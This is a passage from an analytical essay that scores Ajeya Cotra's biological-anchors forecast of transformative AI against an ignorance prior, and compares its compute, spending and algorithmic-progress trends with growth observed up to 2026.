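| By 2031 | 10% | 26% | −1.4 |
| 2031 to 2036 | 5% | 8% | −0.7 |
| 2036 to 2052 | 35% | about 20% | +0.8 |
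| 2052 to 2100 | 28% | about 24% | +0.2 |
| After 2100, or never | 22% | 22% | 0 |

Cotra gives the years from 2036 to 2052 the highest probability, a little over 2% each. Each year before 2036 gets about 1%, and each year from 2052 to 2100 gets about 0.6% on average. The log-uniform prior gives the earliest years the highest probability, about 2.5% each, and the yearly probability then declines.

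Both forecasts make only a few dates nearly impossible. Both excluded the first year or two after 2020, when no developer was about to train anything much larger than GPT-3. Both also assign very little probability to the last two decades of the century if the trends continue at full speed until they reach Cotra's limits, because affordable compute then only doubles between 2078 and 2100. That low probability comes entirely from her economic assumptions, since nothing about brains or evolution makes 2090 less likely than 2070.

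The critics are largely right that we can't use the arrival date to test the framework. If Cotra's distribution is correct, its expected advantage over the flat prior is less than a fifth of a bit over these five periods. We would need 4.3 bits to favour one forecast over the other by 20 to 1, and every row of the table provides less than half of that.

The individual anchors exclude much more than the mixture does. The medium-horizon anchor alone gives transformative AI a probability of roughly 2% by 2031, so an arrival by then would give that anchor a log-score penalty of 5.6 bits. We would therefore learn a good deal from an early arrival about which of Cotra's anchors was closest, but much less about whether the whole set was better than an ignorance prior.

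### Evidence other than the date

In principle, evidence about how much compute AGI takes would be a better test. The framework would fail most clearly if someone trained AGI with far less than 10^24 FLOP. Cotra gives no probability to requirements below 10^23 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, so that result would be evidence against the anchors themselves. But it would be equally strong evidence against a log-uniform prior with the same lower bound.

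Such an outcome would also be hard to recognise. If someone trained AGI with 10^23 FLOP in 2035, a defender could say that algorithms had become a million times more efficient since 2020, making the run equivalent to 10^29 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. The result would contradict the anchors only if somebody had measured the algorithmic gain independently. In any case, a leading developer is unlikely to produce the first AGI with a run that small. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates Anthropic's Mythos at about 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times the raw lifetime figure.

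At the other end, developers might go well beyond 10^41 effective FLOP without getting AGI. That would be evidence against every anchor, regardless of prices and budgets. Cotra would lose 3.3 bits because she reserved 10% for this outcome, and the log-uniform prior, which reserves 20%, would lose 2.3. If her trends hold, nobody could run this test for decades. Even then the result would be ambiguous, because her hypotheses assume that researchers have suitable data and training environments, and a defender could blame a lack of either.

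A weaker version of this test begins much earlier. Each year without transformative AI lowers the probability of the anchors that require less compute and raises the probability of everything else proportionally. If transformative AI still hasn't arrived by the end of 2052, the 10% probability that Cotra assigns to all her anchors failing rises to 20%.

Developers might also train larger models and find them hardly any better. This would affect the three neural-network anchors, which carry 65% of the weight, but not the evolution anchor. Cotra describes two ways it could happen. Training might get stuck in poor solutions however much compute developers used, or it might work but need a model far larger than the brain, or far more than ten data points per parameter. In the second case, progress would continue more slowly than she expected. Either would probably undermine her growth inputs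 too, since companies don't double their spending every two years on something that has stopped improving.

Finally, the compute requirement might fall suddenly, and Yudkowsky expects something like this. Besides his objection about the methods of 2006, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* gives a more recent example. Cotra's halving rate implies that researchers using only techniques from 2017 or earlier could have matched GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, with only about twice its compute. Yudkowsky finds that implausible too.

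A sudden fall in the compute requirement would contradict the growth inputs. Cotra's estimate of what 2020 algorithms needed could still be right, but it would no longer matter. She also allowed for jumps to some extent. In a passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes, she distinguishes steady improvement from a breakthrough that takes the requirement from "astronomically large" to "broadly feasible".

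All these tests are weaker than they look, because Cotra says in a footnote to her report that an anchor counts as correct if any successful training run uses an amount of compute well within that anchor's distribution, even if the run is nothing like the one she described. For example, a model a thousandth the size of a brain, trained on very long tasks, could confirm the medium-horizon anchor. This criterion is reasonable for forecasting dates, which depend only on the amount of compute. But under it, a success between 10^28 and 10^41 FLOP would not show that the compute required is related to the brain.

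### Tests that don't need AGI

Cotra makes one prediction that researchers could check at any time. If her comparison between brains and neural networks is sound, the AI systems of 2020 should have been much less capable than mice and only somewhat more capable than bees. She found this "not obviously inconsistent" with what she saw, which is a weak standard for a prediction to meet.

Nobody knows how to compare a language model's abilities with a bee's. In her 2022 update, Cotra admitted that she had been unsure what her framework implied about near-term progress, and asked how good a mouse would be at coding if people had bred it for that over thousands of years. Without an answer, the framework would seem to fit almost anything developers built.

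In the discussion under Yudkowsky's 2025 post *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a researcher makes a more workable proposal. He defends the anchors as the worst way of predicting timelines "except all those other approaches that have been tried". In his view, they rest on the claim that human engineering lags behind nature by roughly the same factor in different fields at any given time. If cameras, engines and solar panels all lag behind their biological counterparts by about the same factor, perhaps computers lag behind brains by that factor too.

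He concedes that the written evidence for this is a single eight-page document and that he couldn't reproduce its choice of measurements. He suggests several checks:

- State exactly which measurements the claim covers, and why it compares brain size with network size instead of a brain's lifetime computation with a network's training compute.
- Compare many more pairs of natural and artificial devices.
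- Repeat the comparison with the technology of 2000 and of 1950. If the gap was constant across fields in those years as well, every field should have closed it at a similar rate.

These would test the anchors without using the growth inputs. They would also distinguish the anchors from a log-uniform prior, which implies nothing about cameras or engines. If the gap varied by ten orders of magnitude from field to field, there would be no special reason to guess a brain-sized network.

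### Changing the biological quantity

Cotra's anchors followed several attempts to use biology to predict when AGI would arrive, including Moravec's, which forecast 2010. In 2001 the inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated the brain's speed at 2 × 10^16 operations per second, two thousand times Moravec's figure, and expected a $1,000 computer to match it in 2023. Around 2006, someone online based the estimate on evolution's 10^43 operations instead of the brain's speed. Cotra then gave most of the weight to the compute needed to train a brain-sized network.

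Yudkowsky thinks forecasters who use biological anchors keep making the same mistake. In his account, each one finds that the last measured the wrong biological quantity, measures another, and concludes that the problem is fixed. He grants that an argument sometimes has only one flaw and works once somebody corrects it, so the earlier failures justify scepticism about later versions but don't prove them wrong.

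Popper accepted a repair to a theory if it made the theory easier to test, and rejected it if it only protected the theory from a bad result. The move to training compute does fairly well by that rule. In Moravec's day a programmer wrote a chess program and ran it, and hardly any AI system had a long, expensive training phase. Yudkowsky himself says Moravec could not have known this would change. Cotra's correction followed a real change in how developers build AI, and it added measurable quantities, such as how much more data a larger model needs.

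The move to 10^43 operations does worse. It pushed the date far into the future without adding anything anyone could check in the meantime.

In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky rejects the premise that Moravec's forecast was bad. He says that Moravec's 1988 prediction of AGI between 2010 and 2020 looks impressive if the true date is around 2060, because most people at the time would have dismissed the whole idea. He adds that the forecast looks even better if AGI arrives between 2025 and 2040, as Yudkowsky seems to expect. This is a fair defence of Moravec against people who thought AGI was centuries away. It is weaker support for biological anchors, because a guess of "a few decades" with no calculation behind it would have done equally well.

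A commenter in the 2025 discussion explains that the existence of such a calculation is weak evidence because people produce shaky arguments for AGI arriving in each decade of the century. A shaky argument for 2050 is therefore nearly as likely to appear if 2050 is wrong as if it is right.

### Always thirty years away

Yudkowsky also compares Cotra's date with a rule he credits to Charles Platt, that forecasters always put strong AI thirty years away. Cotra published in 2020 and settled on 2050. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge cited the rule in a 1993 speech for NASA. Vinge wrote in the abstract that superhuman intelligence would be possible "within thirty years", and said in the body of the speech that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

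Thirty years may simply be what sounds reasonable, because it is soon enough to be interesting but too far away for anyone to look foolish. A forecaster drawn to that number can adjust the model's inputs until they produce it. When the Open Philanthropy character in Yudkowsky's dialogue mentions the halving time for algorithms, Yudkowsky replies that he had been wondering which "tunable underdetermined parameters" had produced the thirty years.

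That parameter was adjustable. The studies Cotra relied on had found halving times of 16 months for image recognition, 13 months for a standard set of optimisation problems, and 13 to 36 months in other fields. She lengthened these to 2 to 3.5 years, arguing that researchers can't directly optimise for a transformative task that nobody has achieved yet, and said there was "massive room for judgment".

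On her trends, the medium-horizon requirement becomes affordable in 2044. If the requirement halves every 16 months instead of every two years, the date doesn't change, because she caps algorithmic progress for that anchor at three orders of magnitude and her slower rate already reaches the cap by 2040. If the forecaster also removes the cap, the date becomes 2039. Together, these two debatable choices about algorithms move the date by about five years. Someone who wanted a particular year would have to push several inputs in the same direction, which is possible but easy for a reader to spot.

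Karnofsky answers that the match with Platt's law is poor. His own median was forty years away, and he knew several people whose medians were fifteen years or less after studying Cotra's report. The data on past forecasts are mixed. In the comments on Karnofsky's reply, Matthew Barnett fitted a regression line to a collection of forecasts, which implied that one made in 2020 should predict a wait of more than thirty years. He then "super arbitrarily" removed every prediction later than 2100, which left a median wait of 25 years and a fit he thought was tolerable. But those forecasts contradict the rule most strongly, so removing them was bound to make the rule look more accurate.

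Karnofsky accepts a milder version of the complaint, that Cotra's date falls in the same comfortable range of "a few decades" as many earlier ones. He replies that, on his view of when AI will arrive, "a few decades" has been a good answer for the last few decades. This defends only some of those forecasts, because someone who always predicts AGI in thirty years can be exactly right only once. If AGI arrives in 2030, a thirty-year forecast made in 2000 was right, but the same forecast made in 2020 was twenty years too late.

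Yudkowsky's Open Philanthropy character also defends Cotra's report by saying it tries to show that the same method would have pointed to about 2050 in earlier years too, so the thirty-year gap in 2020 was a coincidence. Yudkowsky doubts that anyone could have arrived at that date without hindsight, because there are a thousand trends to choose from and people notice afterwards which ones held. Karnofsky's reply gives this doubt some support, since he says that in 1990 there wasn't enough information for estimates like Cotra's to make much sense.

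Even if a backward test produced a stable date, that would be evidence that the growth inputs are steady and wouldn't test the anchors. If prices, budgets and algorithms all follow steady trends, the year in which they meet a fixed requirement is the same whenever the forecaster does the calculation. This would be true whether the requirement was 10^35 FLOP taken from neuroscience or a number chosen at random.

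### Cotra's revision

A wide forecast is legitimate if its author leaves it unchanged and accepts its score. It becomes evasive if she revises it after every surprise and people judge only the latest version. Cotra's forecast is a good test case because she changed it substantially in 2022, two years after finishing it.

| | 2020 forecast | 2022 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | just under 10% | 15% |
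| By 2036 | 15% | 35% |
| Median | 2050 | 2040 |
| By 2050 | 50% | 60% |

Two years without transformative AI should have made her original forecast very slightly later. To make it earlier, she had to change the model's assumptions or bring in evidence from outside it.

Several of her changes concerned the anchors. She had originally imagined AI that could do nearly everything a remote worker does, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought automating most AI research would be enough, because the resulting AI researchers would soon develop the remaining capabilities. Part of the shift therefore reflects an easier target rather than faster progress. She also decided that the first transformative systems might not need to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, which had been her main reason for expecting long horizons. Finally, she added an anchor for a roughly brain-sized language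 model with a horizon of about one second, instead of the 32 seconds in the middle of her short-horizon band. This makes the compute requirement about thirty times smaller, so it would be met roughly four years sooner.

She also corrected her estimate of how much compute a dollar bought in 2020, which had been too low by a factor of nearly ten. That error had shifted her forecast by almost three years. She now expected profitable AI products to attract more research money, and AI itself to speed up some of the research.

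Only a few of her reasons for the shift were observations of how AI had developed. Deep learning had not stalled, which she called a modest update, and progress on some benchmarks had been much faster than forecasters predicted, though she was unsure how much weight to give this. Most of the shift came from reconsidering what the model should contain. That is less suspicious than fitting the model to results, but it also shows how little the biology had determined in 2020.

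The revision is also evidence against the strict form of Platt's law, because her median went from thirty years away to eighteen in two years. She acknowledged that social pressure may still have played a part. She thought wanting to look consistent might have kept her from moving far enough, while most of her friends already expected AI soon.

*Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* argues that a forecast with so many caveats should have stayed private. In 2015 its author had to estimate the size of the 2025 market for carbon-fibre car parts, and persuaded his bosses that no useful estimate was possible. That may well have been right for car parts, but we can see how much Cotra changed her forecast, and which inputs she changed, only because she published her numbers. Both versions can also now be scored. The 2022 forecast will score 1.2 bits better than the 2020 one if transformative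 AI arrives by 2036, and 0.4 bits worse if it doesn't.

The revision also brought Cotra's forecast closer to the ignorance prior, leaving some of the original gap for 2030 and almost none for 2036. Her 2022 figures are 15% by 2030 and 35% by 2036. With her original trends, the log-uniform prior gives about 24% and 34%. Correcting the price of compute for the prior as well raises its 2036 figure to about 38%.

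## How the forecast has fared since 2020

Nobody can judge Cotra's date until transformative AI arrives. Her inputs are easier to judge, because we can compare the trends she projected for spending, hardware prices and algorithms with what has happened in the six years since.

In 2023 Davidson published a successor to Cotra's model, forecasting how quickly AI would go from automating a fifth of all tasks to automating all of them. He used effective compute, as Cotra had, and added the possibility that AI would speed up AI research. Two years later, in a report card on the forecast, John Crox replaced Davidson's growth rates with rates that Epoch AI had measured. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander used Crox's report card to judge Cotra too, since she and Davidson had made similar assumptions.

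### Expected and observed growth

| Growth per year | Cotra, 2020 | Davidson, 2023 | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest run | 2.9-fold to 2025, then 1.4-fold | 1.9-fold | 3.5-fold |
| Compute per dollar | 1.3-fold | Almost flat | 1.5-fold since 2023 |
| Physical compute | About 4-fold to 2025, then 1.9-fold | About 2-fold | 4- to 5-fold |
| Algorithms | 1.2- to 1.4-fold | About 1.25-fold | About 3-fold |
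| Effective compute | About 5-fold to 2025, then 2.4-fold | 2.5-fold | 12- to 15-fold |

The figures in Cotra's column follow from her budgets, prices and halving times, starting from GPT-3. The observed figures for spending and hardware come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard last updated in November 2026. These observed figures are consistent with each other. If spending grows 3.5-fold a year and each dollar buys 1.49 times as much compute each year, physical compute should grow about 5.2-fold a year, which is close to the 5-fold growth Epoch AI measures.

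Cotra expected someone to spend $1 billion on a training run in 2025. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released early that year, cost an estimated $400 million. Her forecast required spending to grow about 200-fold in five years, so missing by a factor of 2.5 is a good result. Superforecasters in the existential-risk tournament (XPT) made their predictions in 2022, with two more years of data, and still expected spending to grow more slowly than she did. This is one reason her median moves to around 2090 when their trends are used in her model.

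She did even better on physical compute. At her 2025 price, $1 billion buys 4 × 10^26 FLOP, and Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 4.6 × 10^26 to train Grok-3, which it released in February 2025. Some of this was luck, because with her original budget and her later, nearly tenfold correction to the price of compute, she would have predicted a run of almost 4 × 10^27 FLOP, several times larger than any known training run by 2025.

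Neither Cotra nor Davidson modelled the length of training runs. According to Epoch AI, longer runs have contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. The omission has done little harm to Cotra's forecast so far, because she predicted the cost of a whole run, and a run twice as long on the same chips costs about twice as much. It may matter more from now on, because Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months make poor economic sense and expects developers to reach that length around 2027.

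Alexander's figures for annual growth in effective compute, 3.6-fold expected and 10.7-fold observed, should be read with caution. He also uses 3.6 for the observed growth in physical compute alone, which he multiplies by 3.0 for algorithms to get 10.7. Crox compares about 2.5-fold in Davidson's original model with about 12-fold in Epoch AI's data. Cotra's inputs average about 3.5-fold a year over the 2020s, so Alexander's expected figure matches her forecast for this decade fairly well, but it is too high for the years after 2025, when her trends give 2.4-fold. Even without her limits on growth, covering the seventeen orders of magnitude between the raw lifetime and evolution figures would take about 45 years at 2.4-fold, compared with 31 at 3.6-fold.

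The observed total also depends on the starting point. Physical compute grew 3.9-fold a year from GPT-3 to a 10^27 FLOP training run in 2026. Epoch AI gets 5-fold a year by fitting a trend to the five largest language models at each time. The figure from GPT-3 is lower because GPT-3 was well above that trend in 2020. Multiplying by three for yearly algorithmic progress gives total growth of about 12-fold a year from GPT-3, or 15-fold on the trend. Both totals are far above what Cotra and Davidson expected, and almost all of Cotra's error so far comes from underestimating algorithmic progress.

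### Thirty per cent a year

Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They rebuilt six image-recognition systems from 2012 to 2019 and trained each one until it matched AlexNet, the best system of 2012. They found that matching AlexNet took 44 times less compute by 2019, an efficiency gain of about 70% a year.

The 30% annual rate that Alexander quotes is therefore slower than anything Hernandez and Brown measured. It reflects Cotra's adjustment for the difficulty of optimising algorithms for a task that no AI has yet performed. Over six years, 30% a year compounds to a gain of about 5-fold, 70% to about 23-fold and 200% to about 730-fold. On a logarithmic scale, her adjustment accounts for about a third of the gap between 5-fold and 730-fold, and the difference between the image study and later estimates accounts for the rest.

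Alexander attributes the larger part to the choice of task. Researchers had already reached AlexNet's accuracy in 2012, so they had found the easy improvements early. Later work showed that the measured speed of algorithmic progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks, and frontier AI tasks are hard.

Cotra had warned readers that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on this input than on any other main part of her model. She knew of one other systematic study, Katja Grace's from 2013, but didn't examine it in detail because it mostly predated deep learning.

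The later estimates are less solid than their agreement suggests. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three, with halving times of eight, six and seven and a half months, which equal efficiency gains of roughly 3- to 4-fold a year. The eight-month figure is Epoch AI's estimate for the compute needed to train a model to a given level. The six-month figure is a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. The third comes from *The Price of Progress* (Thompson, 2025), which found that the price of running a model fell 5- to 10-fold a year for a given benchmark score, or about 3-fold after removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware. A developer can make a model cheaper to run without making it cheaper to train, so only Epoch AI's figure directly measures what Cotra was trying to forecast.

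Even that figure measures something slightly different from Cotra's input, which was the rate at which the compute requirement for a transformative model falls. Nobody can observe that rate before somebody trains such a model. Faster progress on existing benchmarks is good evidence that she was too pessimistic, but her reason for expecting slower progress on the transformative task could still be partly right.

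### One wrong input, or several?

Alexander concludes that Cotra's model was sound but that one bad estimate, of algorithmic progress, made its forecast wrong. He writes that correcting this estimate alone "would have gotten it very close" to the dates people now consider plausible, and cites Crox's result that Davidson's model predicts AGI in 2030 when run with Epoch AI's numbers.

Crox's forecast of 2030 also depends on a lower compute requirement. Davidson's model originally predicted full automation of the economy in about 2040 (Alexander gives 2043). Crox's faster growth in compute and algorithms alone moves that date to late 2034. His cut in the compute requirement, from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP measured with 2022 algorithms, alone moves it further, to 2032. The two changes together give late 2028, and the average over his scenarios, some of which include a slowdown in growth, is 2030.

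Crox based the lower requirement on what AI could already do. He guessed that AI systems in late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, and used Davidson's estimate that going from 1% to 100% takes six orders of magnitude more effective compute. If algorithms improved threefold a year between 2020 and 2022, his requirement is about 2 × 10^33 FLOP on Cotra's scale, roughly two orders of magnitude below her median. Her estimate may therefore have been too high as well, though Crox's figure depends heavily on his 2.5% guess, and he thinks the true share could be anywhere from 1% to 10%.

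Another problem is that Cotra's model limits the total gain from algorithms. Improving threefold a year, algorithms had gained 2.9 orders of magnitude by 2026, nearly all of the three she allowed for the medium-horizon network.

Alexander is right that the fault in Cotra's forecast lies mostly in her treatment of algorithms, but correcting her rate of algorithmic progress in 2020 would not have been enough to fix it. Her model also limits how far algorithms can improve, and with that limit in place, the medium-horizon requirement would still have become affordable only in about 2044. Correcting the rate and removing the limit moves that date to 2032, and moves the median of her whole mixture from 2052 to about 2034.

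Errors in an annual rate are unusually damaging because they compound. Cotra's rate was too low by a factor of 2.3, and after six years the error had grown to a factor of about 150. By comparison, multiplying five independent guesses, each wrong by a factor of two, typically gives a product wrong by a factor of about five, because the errors partly cancel.

### Treating uncertain rates as fixed

Two critics had noticed the weakness before the data were available. The blogger nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's model depended mostly on one assumption, that Moore's law (the steady fall in the price of computing) would continue. If it does, developers will eventually have enough compute for almost any method. He also noted in passing that the forecast for algorithms depended on a single paper about image classifiers, and complained that Cotra had "spent time on the wrong things".

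Nostalgebraist mainly criticised Cotra's assumption about the price of compute. That criticism has mattered little so far, because the price has fallen at about the rate she expected. He mentioned the input that proved wrong only in an aside. Alexander says nostalgebraist was right that a complicated model can depend on one or two numbers, even if he emphasised the wrong one.

In 2022, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, wrote that he thought Cotra's forecast was overconfident because she treated the halving times for prices and algorithms as single fixed values instead of distributions. With two more years of data, he also expected algorithms to improve faster than she had predicted.

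By a rough calculation, if Cotra had put a 20% probability on algorithmic progress of threefold a year with no limit, her forecast for 2031 would have been around a 15% chance of transformative AI instead of about 10%. On her trends for spending and prices, the largest training run of 2031 uses about 1.7 × 10^28 physical FLOP. That is equivalent to 2 × 10^29 effective FLOP at her rate of algorithmic progress, or 3 × 10^33 at the faster rate. The difference, about four orders of magnitude, is larger than the gap between the medians of her short- and medium-horizon anchors. Her distribution of requirements gives about a 10% chance at the lower figure and about a third at the higher one.

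The same change would have raised the log-uniform prior's figure for 2031 from 26% to about 30%. Both forecasts used the same growth rates, so the errors in those rates don't favour one over the other. They do show that Cotra accounted for uncertainty in the wrong place. She spread the compute requirement over more than a dozen orders of magnitude but treated as fixed a growth rate that could move the answer by four orders of magnitude.

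### Where the largest training runs stand

Epoch AI names xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, as the largest known training run. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a newer New York Times estimate that OpenAI used nearly 10^27 operations to train GPT-6 Astra, over fifty million times as many as it used for GPT-1 in 2018. That estimate for Astra is close to the earlier one for Anthropic's Mythos, so 10^27 is a reasonable round number for the frontier in late 2026. Cotra's trends give about 7 × 10^26 for the same year.

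These figures are uncertain because developers seldom publish training compute. For some models, Epoch AI has to infer it from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. This is accurate enough to locate the frontier among the anchors, since even a fivefold error is less than one order of magnitude.

The conversion to effective compute is much less certain.

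| Algorithmic progress, 2020 to 2026 | Total gain | Effective compute of a 10^27 FLOP run | Gap to the short-horizon median of 10^31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving every three years, as Cotra assumed | 4-fold | 4 × 10^27 | 3.4 orders |
| Halving every 16 months, as in the image study | 23-fold | 2 × 10^28 | 2.6 orders |
| Threefold a year | 730-fold | 7 × 10^29 | 1.1 orders |
| Fourfold a year | 4,100-fold | 4 × 10^30 | 0.4 orders |

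If algorithmic efficiency has improved threefold a year, the largest training runs of 2026 have reached a level of effective compute that Cotra expected in about 2032. They are still 4.6 orders of magnitude below her medium-horizon anchor and eleven orders of magnitude below her evolution anchor.

The largest training run is also becoming a less complete measure of what developers do. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 because it got better returns from post-training, which refines a model after its main training. The company's projected spending on research compute still rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, and much of that pays for experiments, which counts of final training runs leave out.

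### Passing an anchor does not eliminate it

Years ago, developers passed the raw lifetime figure of 10^24 FLOP. GPT-4, released in 2023, used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The largest training runs have only now reached 10^27 FLOP of physical compute, the median Cotra gave the lifetime anchor before removing its lowest values. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, effective compute, which counts those gains, passed her final median of 10^28 FLOP somewhere between GPT-4 and Grok-3.

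With the methods developers have used, doing as much computation as a growing child has not made a machine as capable as an adult. This contradicts a simple reading of the lifetime anchor, but Cotra never held that reading. She gave the anchor a standard deviation of about five orders of magnitude, and passing its median removes only half of its probability. If the anchor is treated as a bell curve with the low end cut off, roughly 40% of its probability still lies above 7 × 10^29 FLOP, so its weight falls from 5% to about 2%. By a similar estimate, the short-horizon anchor has lost about a third of its 20%, even though developers have not yet reached its median.

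Alexander rejects the short-horizon anchor for another reason. The organisation METR tests how long a task AI systems can complete. By February 2026, when Alexander was writing, it had found that they could do most tasks that take people seconds and were working through tasks that take hours. Since AI had passed the seconds stage without becoming AGI, he concludes that "the 'seconds' anchor is ruled out".

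This confuses two kinds of horizon. METR measures the length of the tasks a finished system can do. Cotra's horizon is the length of experience that makes up one useful data point during training. Models trained mostly on next-word prediction, where each data point is short, can now do hours of work, which is evidence for her short-horizon hypothesis. To rule the anchor out, developers would have to go far beyond its median of 10^31 effective FLOP without success, and at recent growth rates they won't reach the median until about the end of 2027.

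All of this assumes that developers gave each big run suitable data and training methods.

### Should a forecast be judged by its date?

A good deal of evidence supports Alexander's defence of Cotra. She expected progress to come from larger training runs when many people thought deep learning would soon stall. Developers then carried out such runs, on roughly the scale she predicted. Yudkowsky's main objection was that some unforeseen new approach would make her calculation irrelevant, and Alexander also argues that this has not happened.

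A critic on LessWrong replied that a forecast is judged by whether it was correct. The critic considered Cotra's forecast bad and Yudkowsky's much better, and thought her report probably worsened the policies of people who relied on it. On this view, doing well on intermediate quantities doesn't excuse the forecast, because readers of a timelines report want to know when to prepare. Someone who planned around 2050 would have prepared too slowly if AGI comes in the early 2030s.

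That is a fair standard, but neither side can apply it yet. When Alexander says Cotra's conclusion was "twenty years too late" and the critic declares Yudkowsky the winner, they are comparing her forecast with what well-informed people now expect. Those people have all watched the same growth in compute, so their forecasts are not independent. If progress stalls for a decade, her original median could still prove the most accurate of these forecasts. Nobody can score Yudkowsky either, because he never published probabilities.

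They also disagree about whether a new approach has already arrived. Since late 2024, developers have trained "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering and so use more compute each time they run. The critic thinks this approach explains much of the recent speed-up and is the sort of change Yudkowsky had in mind. GPT-5 probably used no more than ten times GPT-4's training compute, whereas each earlier generation had used about a hundred times its predecessor's. Alexander thinks the change is real but too small to matter across many orders of magnitude.

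Epoch AI's data partly support the critic. On its capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, the best models have gained 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Cotra's model can represent compute spent after training only as a gain in algorithmic efficiency. One respondent argued that the gain from reasoning won't last, because long reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person to do the work. If that is right, developers got a couple of years' progress cheaply and will again depend on training compute.

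A reader of Alexander's essay suggested a less charitable explanation of the miss, that social pressure had more or less fixed the answer in advance. If Cotra had found a faster rate for algorithms, the reader argued, she would have adjusted something else until the date sounded reasonable. Alexander replied that he had considered this but come to believe it less, because only one suitable study existed and most of her other inputs were about right, which left little room for adjustment. The reader answered that there had been room, pointing to her 2022 revision, in which about five changes shortened the forecast and none of them was simply a faster rate for algorithms. Cotra could also have adjusted her limits on algorithmic gains, which no study fixed and which constrained the date as effectively as the rate did.

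### Scores for arrival in 2028, 2036 and 2050

The hypothetical dates below use Cotra's and Davidson's published probabilities. Neither published a figure for every year, so the table spreads each probability evenly over the years it covers. Davidson's two figures for his log-uniform prior, 15% and 29%, stop at 2036, so the last column extends the prior with Cotra's growth trends.

| Arrival | Cotra, probability per year | Davidson's prior, $100 million run | Davidson's prior, $100 billion run | Davidson's prior with Cotra's trends |
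|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 0.9% | 0.9% | 1.8% | 2.4% |
| 2036 | 1.0% | 0.9% | 1.8% | 1.6% |
| 2050 | 2.2% | – | – | 1.2% |

On the logarithmic score, an arrival in 2028 would leave Cotra's forecast level with the conservative version of the prior, 1.0 bit behind the aggressive version, and 1.4 bits behind the prior if both use her trends. An arrival in 2050 would put her forecast 0.8 bits ahead.

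For an arrival in 2036, Cotra's forecast scores between 0.1 bits better and 0.9 bits worse than the prior. The result is sensitive to the exact year because her yearly probability is rising from about 1% to over 2% around then. With her trends, an arrival in 2037 would put her forecast about 0.8 bits ahead of the prior.

Cotra forecasts transformative AI, while Davidson forecasts AGI. A system could meet Davidson's definition of AGI several years before it transforms the economy, or cheaper and narrower systems could transform the economy first. The difference matters because a two-year gap between the events is enough to reverse the comparison in the mid-2030s.

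If the largest training runs have reached 7 × 10^29 effective FLOP without producing transformative AI, they have ruled out about 11% of Cotra's distribution of compute requirements and 28% of the log-uniform prior. This slightly favors Cotra's distribution, by about 0.3 bits.

So far, each failure has raised the lowest amount of compute that might be enough, but we can't tell from the record how far above that the requirement is. The results of these six years would have been the same whether the requirement was 10^31 or 10^40 FLOP.

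The date transformative AI arrives and the compute it takes could easily favour different forecasts. If growth continues at 10.7-fold a year, the largest runs of mid-2028 will reach about 3 × 10^31 effective FLOP, close to the median of Cotra's short-horizon anchor. Her distribution gives that order of magnitude at least as much probability as the log-uniform prior. If transformative AI arrived then, her forecast would score up to 1.4 bits worse than an ignorance prior on the date, but no worse on the compute.

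## Anchors taken from measured AI performance

Forecasters who don't trust biological estimates of how much compute would be enough can work from what AI systems already do and how fast they improve. Several have tried this within Cotra's framework, in which the supply of effective compute grows until it meets a requirement.

### Twelve more orders of magnitude

In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the forecasting group AI Futures Project, imagined that every computer had suddenly become 10^12 times faster in 2016. DeepMind would then have trained its StarCraft player with 10^35 FLOP instead of 10^23, and OpenAI would have had as much for GPT-3. He asked what the two companies could have built, and how likely some of it was to have been transformative by the end of 2020.

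This amounts to asking whether the compute requirement with 2020 algorithms is below 10^35 FLOP. Cotra's median was about 10^35, so her answer was roughly 50%. Kokotajlo's was 90%, and he said it would have been 99% if he had ignored other people's disagreement. He described five projects:

- Enlarge the StarCraft player to the size of a human brain and train it on 30,000 video games, for about 10^34 FLOP.
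- Train a language model with 10^17 parameters, also for about 10^34 FLOP, and have copies of it split up tasks, delegate the pieces and check the results.
- Rerun evolution in a virtual world, which would have to be a million times more efficient than Cotra's 10^41 FLOP.
- Use evolutionary search to design machines inside very detailed physical simulations.
- Simulate a scanned human brain, filling in the missing details at random, and search through ten billion variations.

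Only one of these has to work. If each had an even chance and the chances were independent, at least one would succeed 97% of the time, but they aren't independent. Kokotajlo later gave perhaps a 20% chance that the gains from scaling would level off within six orders of magnitude, which would probably make both of the first two projects fail. Developers have since increased effective compute by about six orders of magnitude, and the gains have continued. However, better algorithms supplied nearly half of that growth, so this is not a clean test.

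Kokotajlo's limit of 10^35 FLOP is AlphaStar's training compute plus twelve orders of magnitude, so it doesn't depend on biology, although three of his projects do use the size of the brain, the compute used by evolution or a model of the neuron. Cotra put half of her probability above this limit, while Kokotajlo puts a tenth there. He estimates that even putting 80% of the probability at or below the limit would bring her median forward by about ten years.

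Davidson's log-uniform prior gives about 51% to requirements below 10^35. Raising that to 90% and changing nothing else adds half a bit of relative entropy, at least as much as all six of Cotra's anchors together. That half bit measures how much Kokotajlo claims to know, but his evidence was mostly the reader's reaction to five descriptions. One critic complained that the quantities sounded big but had no scale. For example, nobody can say whether 50,000 generations of artificial selection are enough without knowing how much a generation achieves. Kokotajlo answered that a trillion is just a number to him too, and that the real argument is the measured trend in what larger models can do, which his essay had mostly left out.

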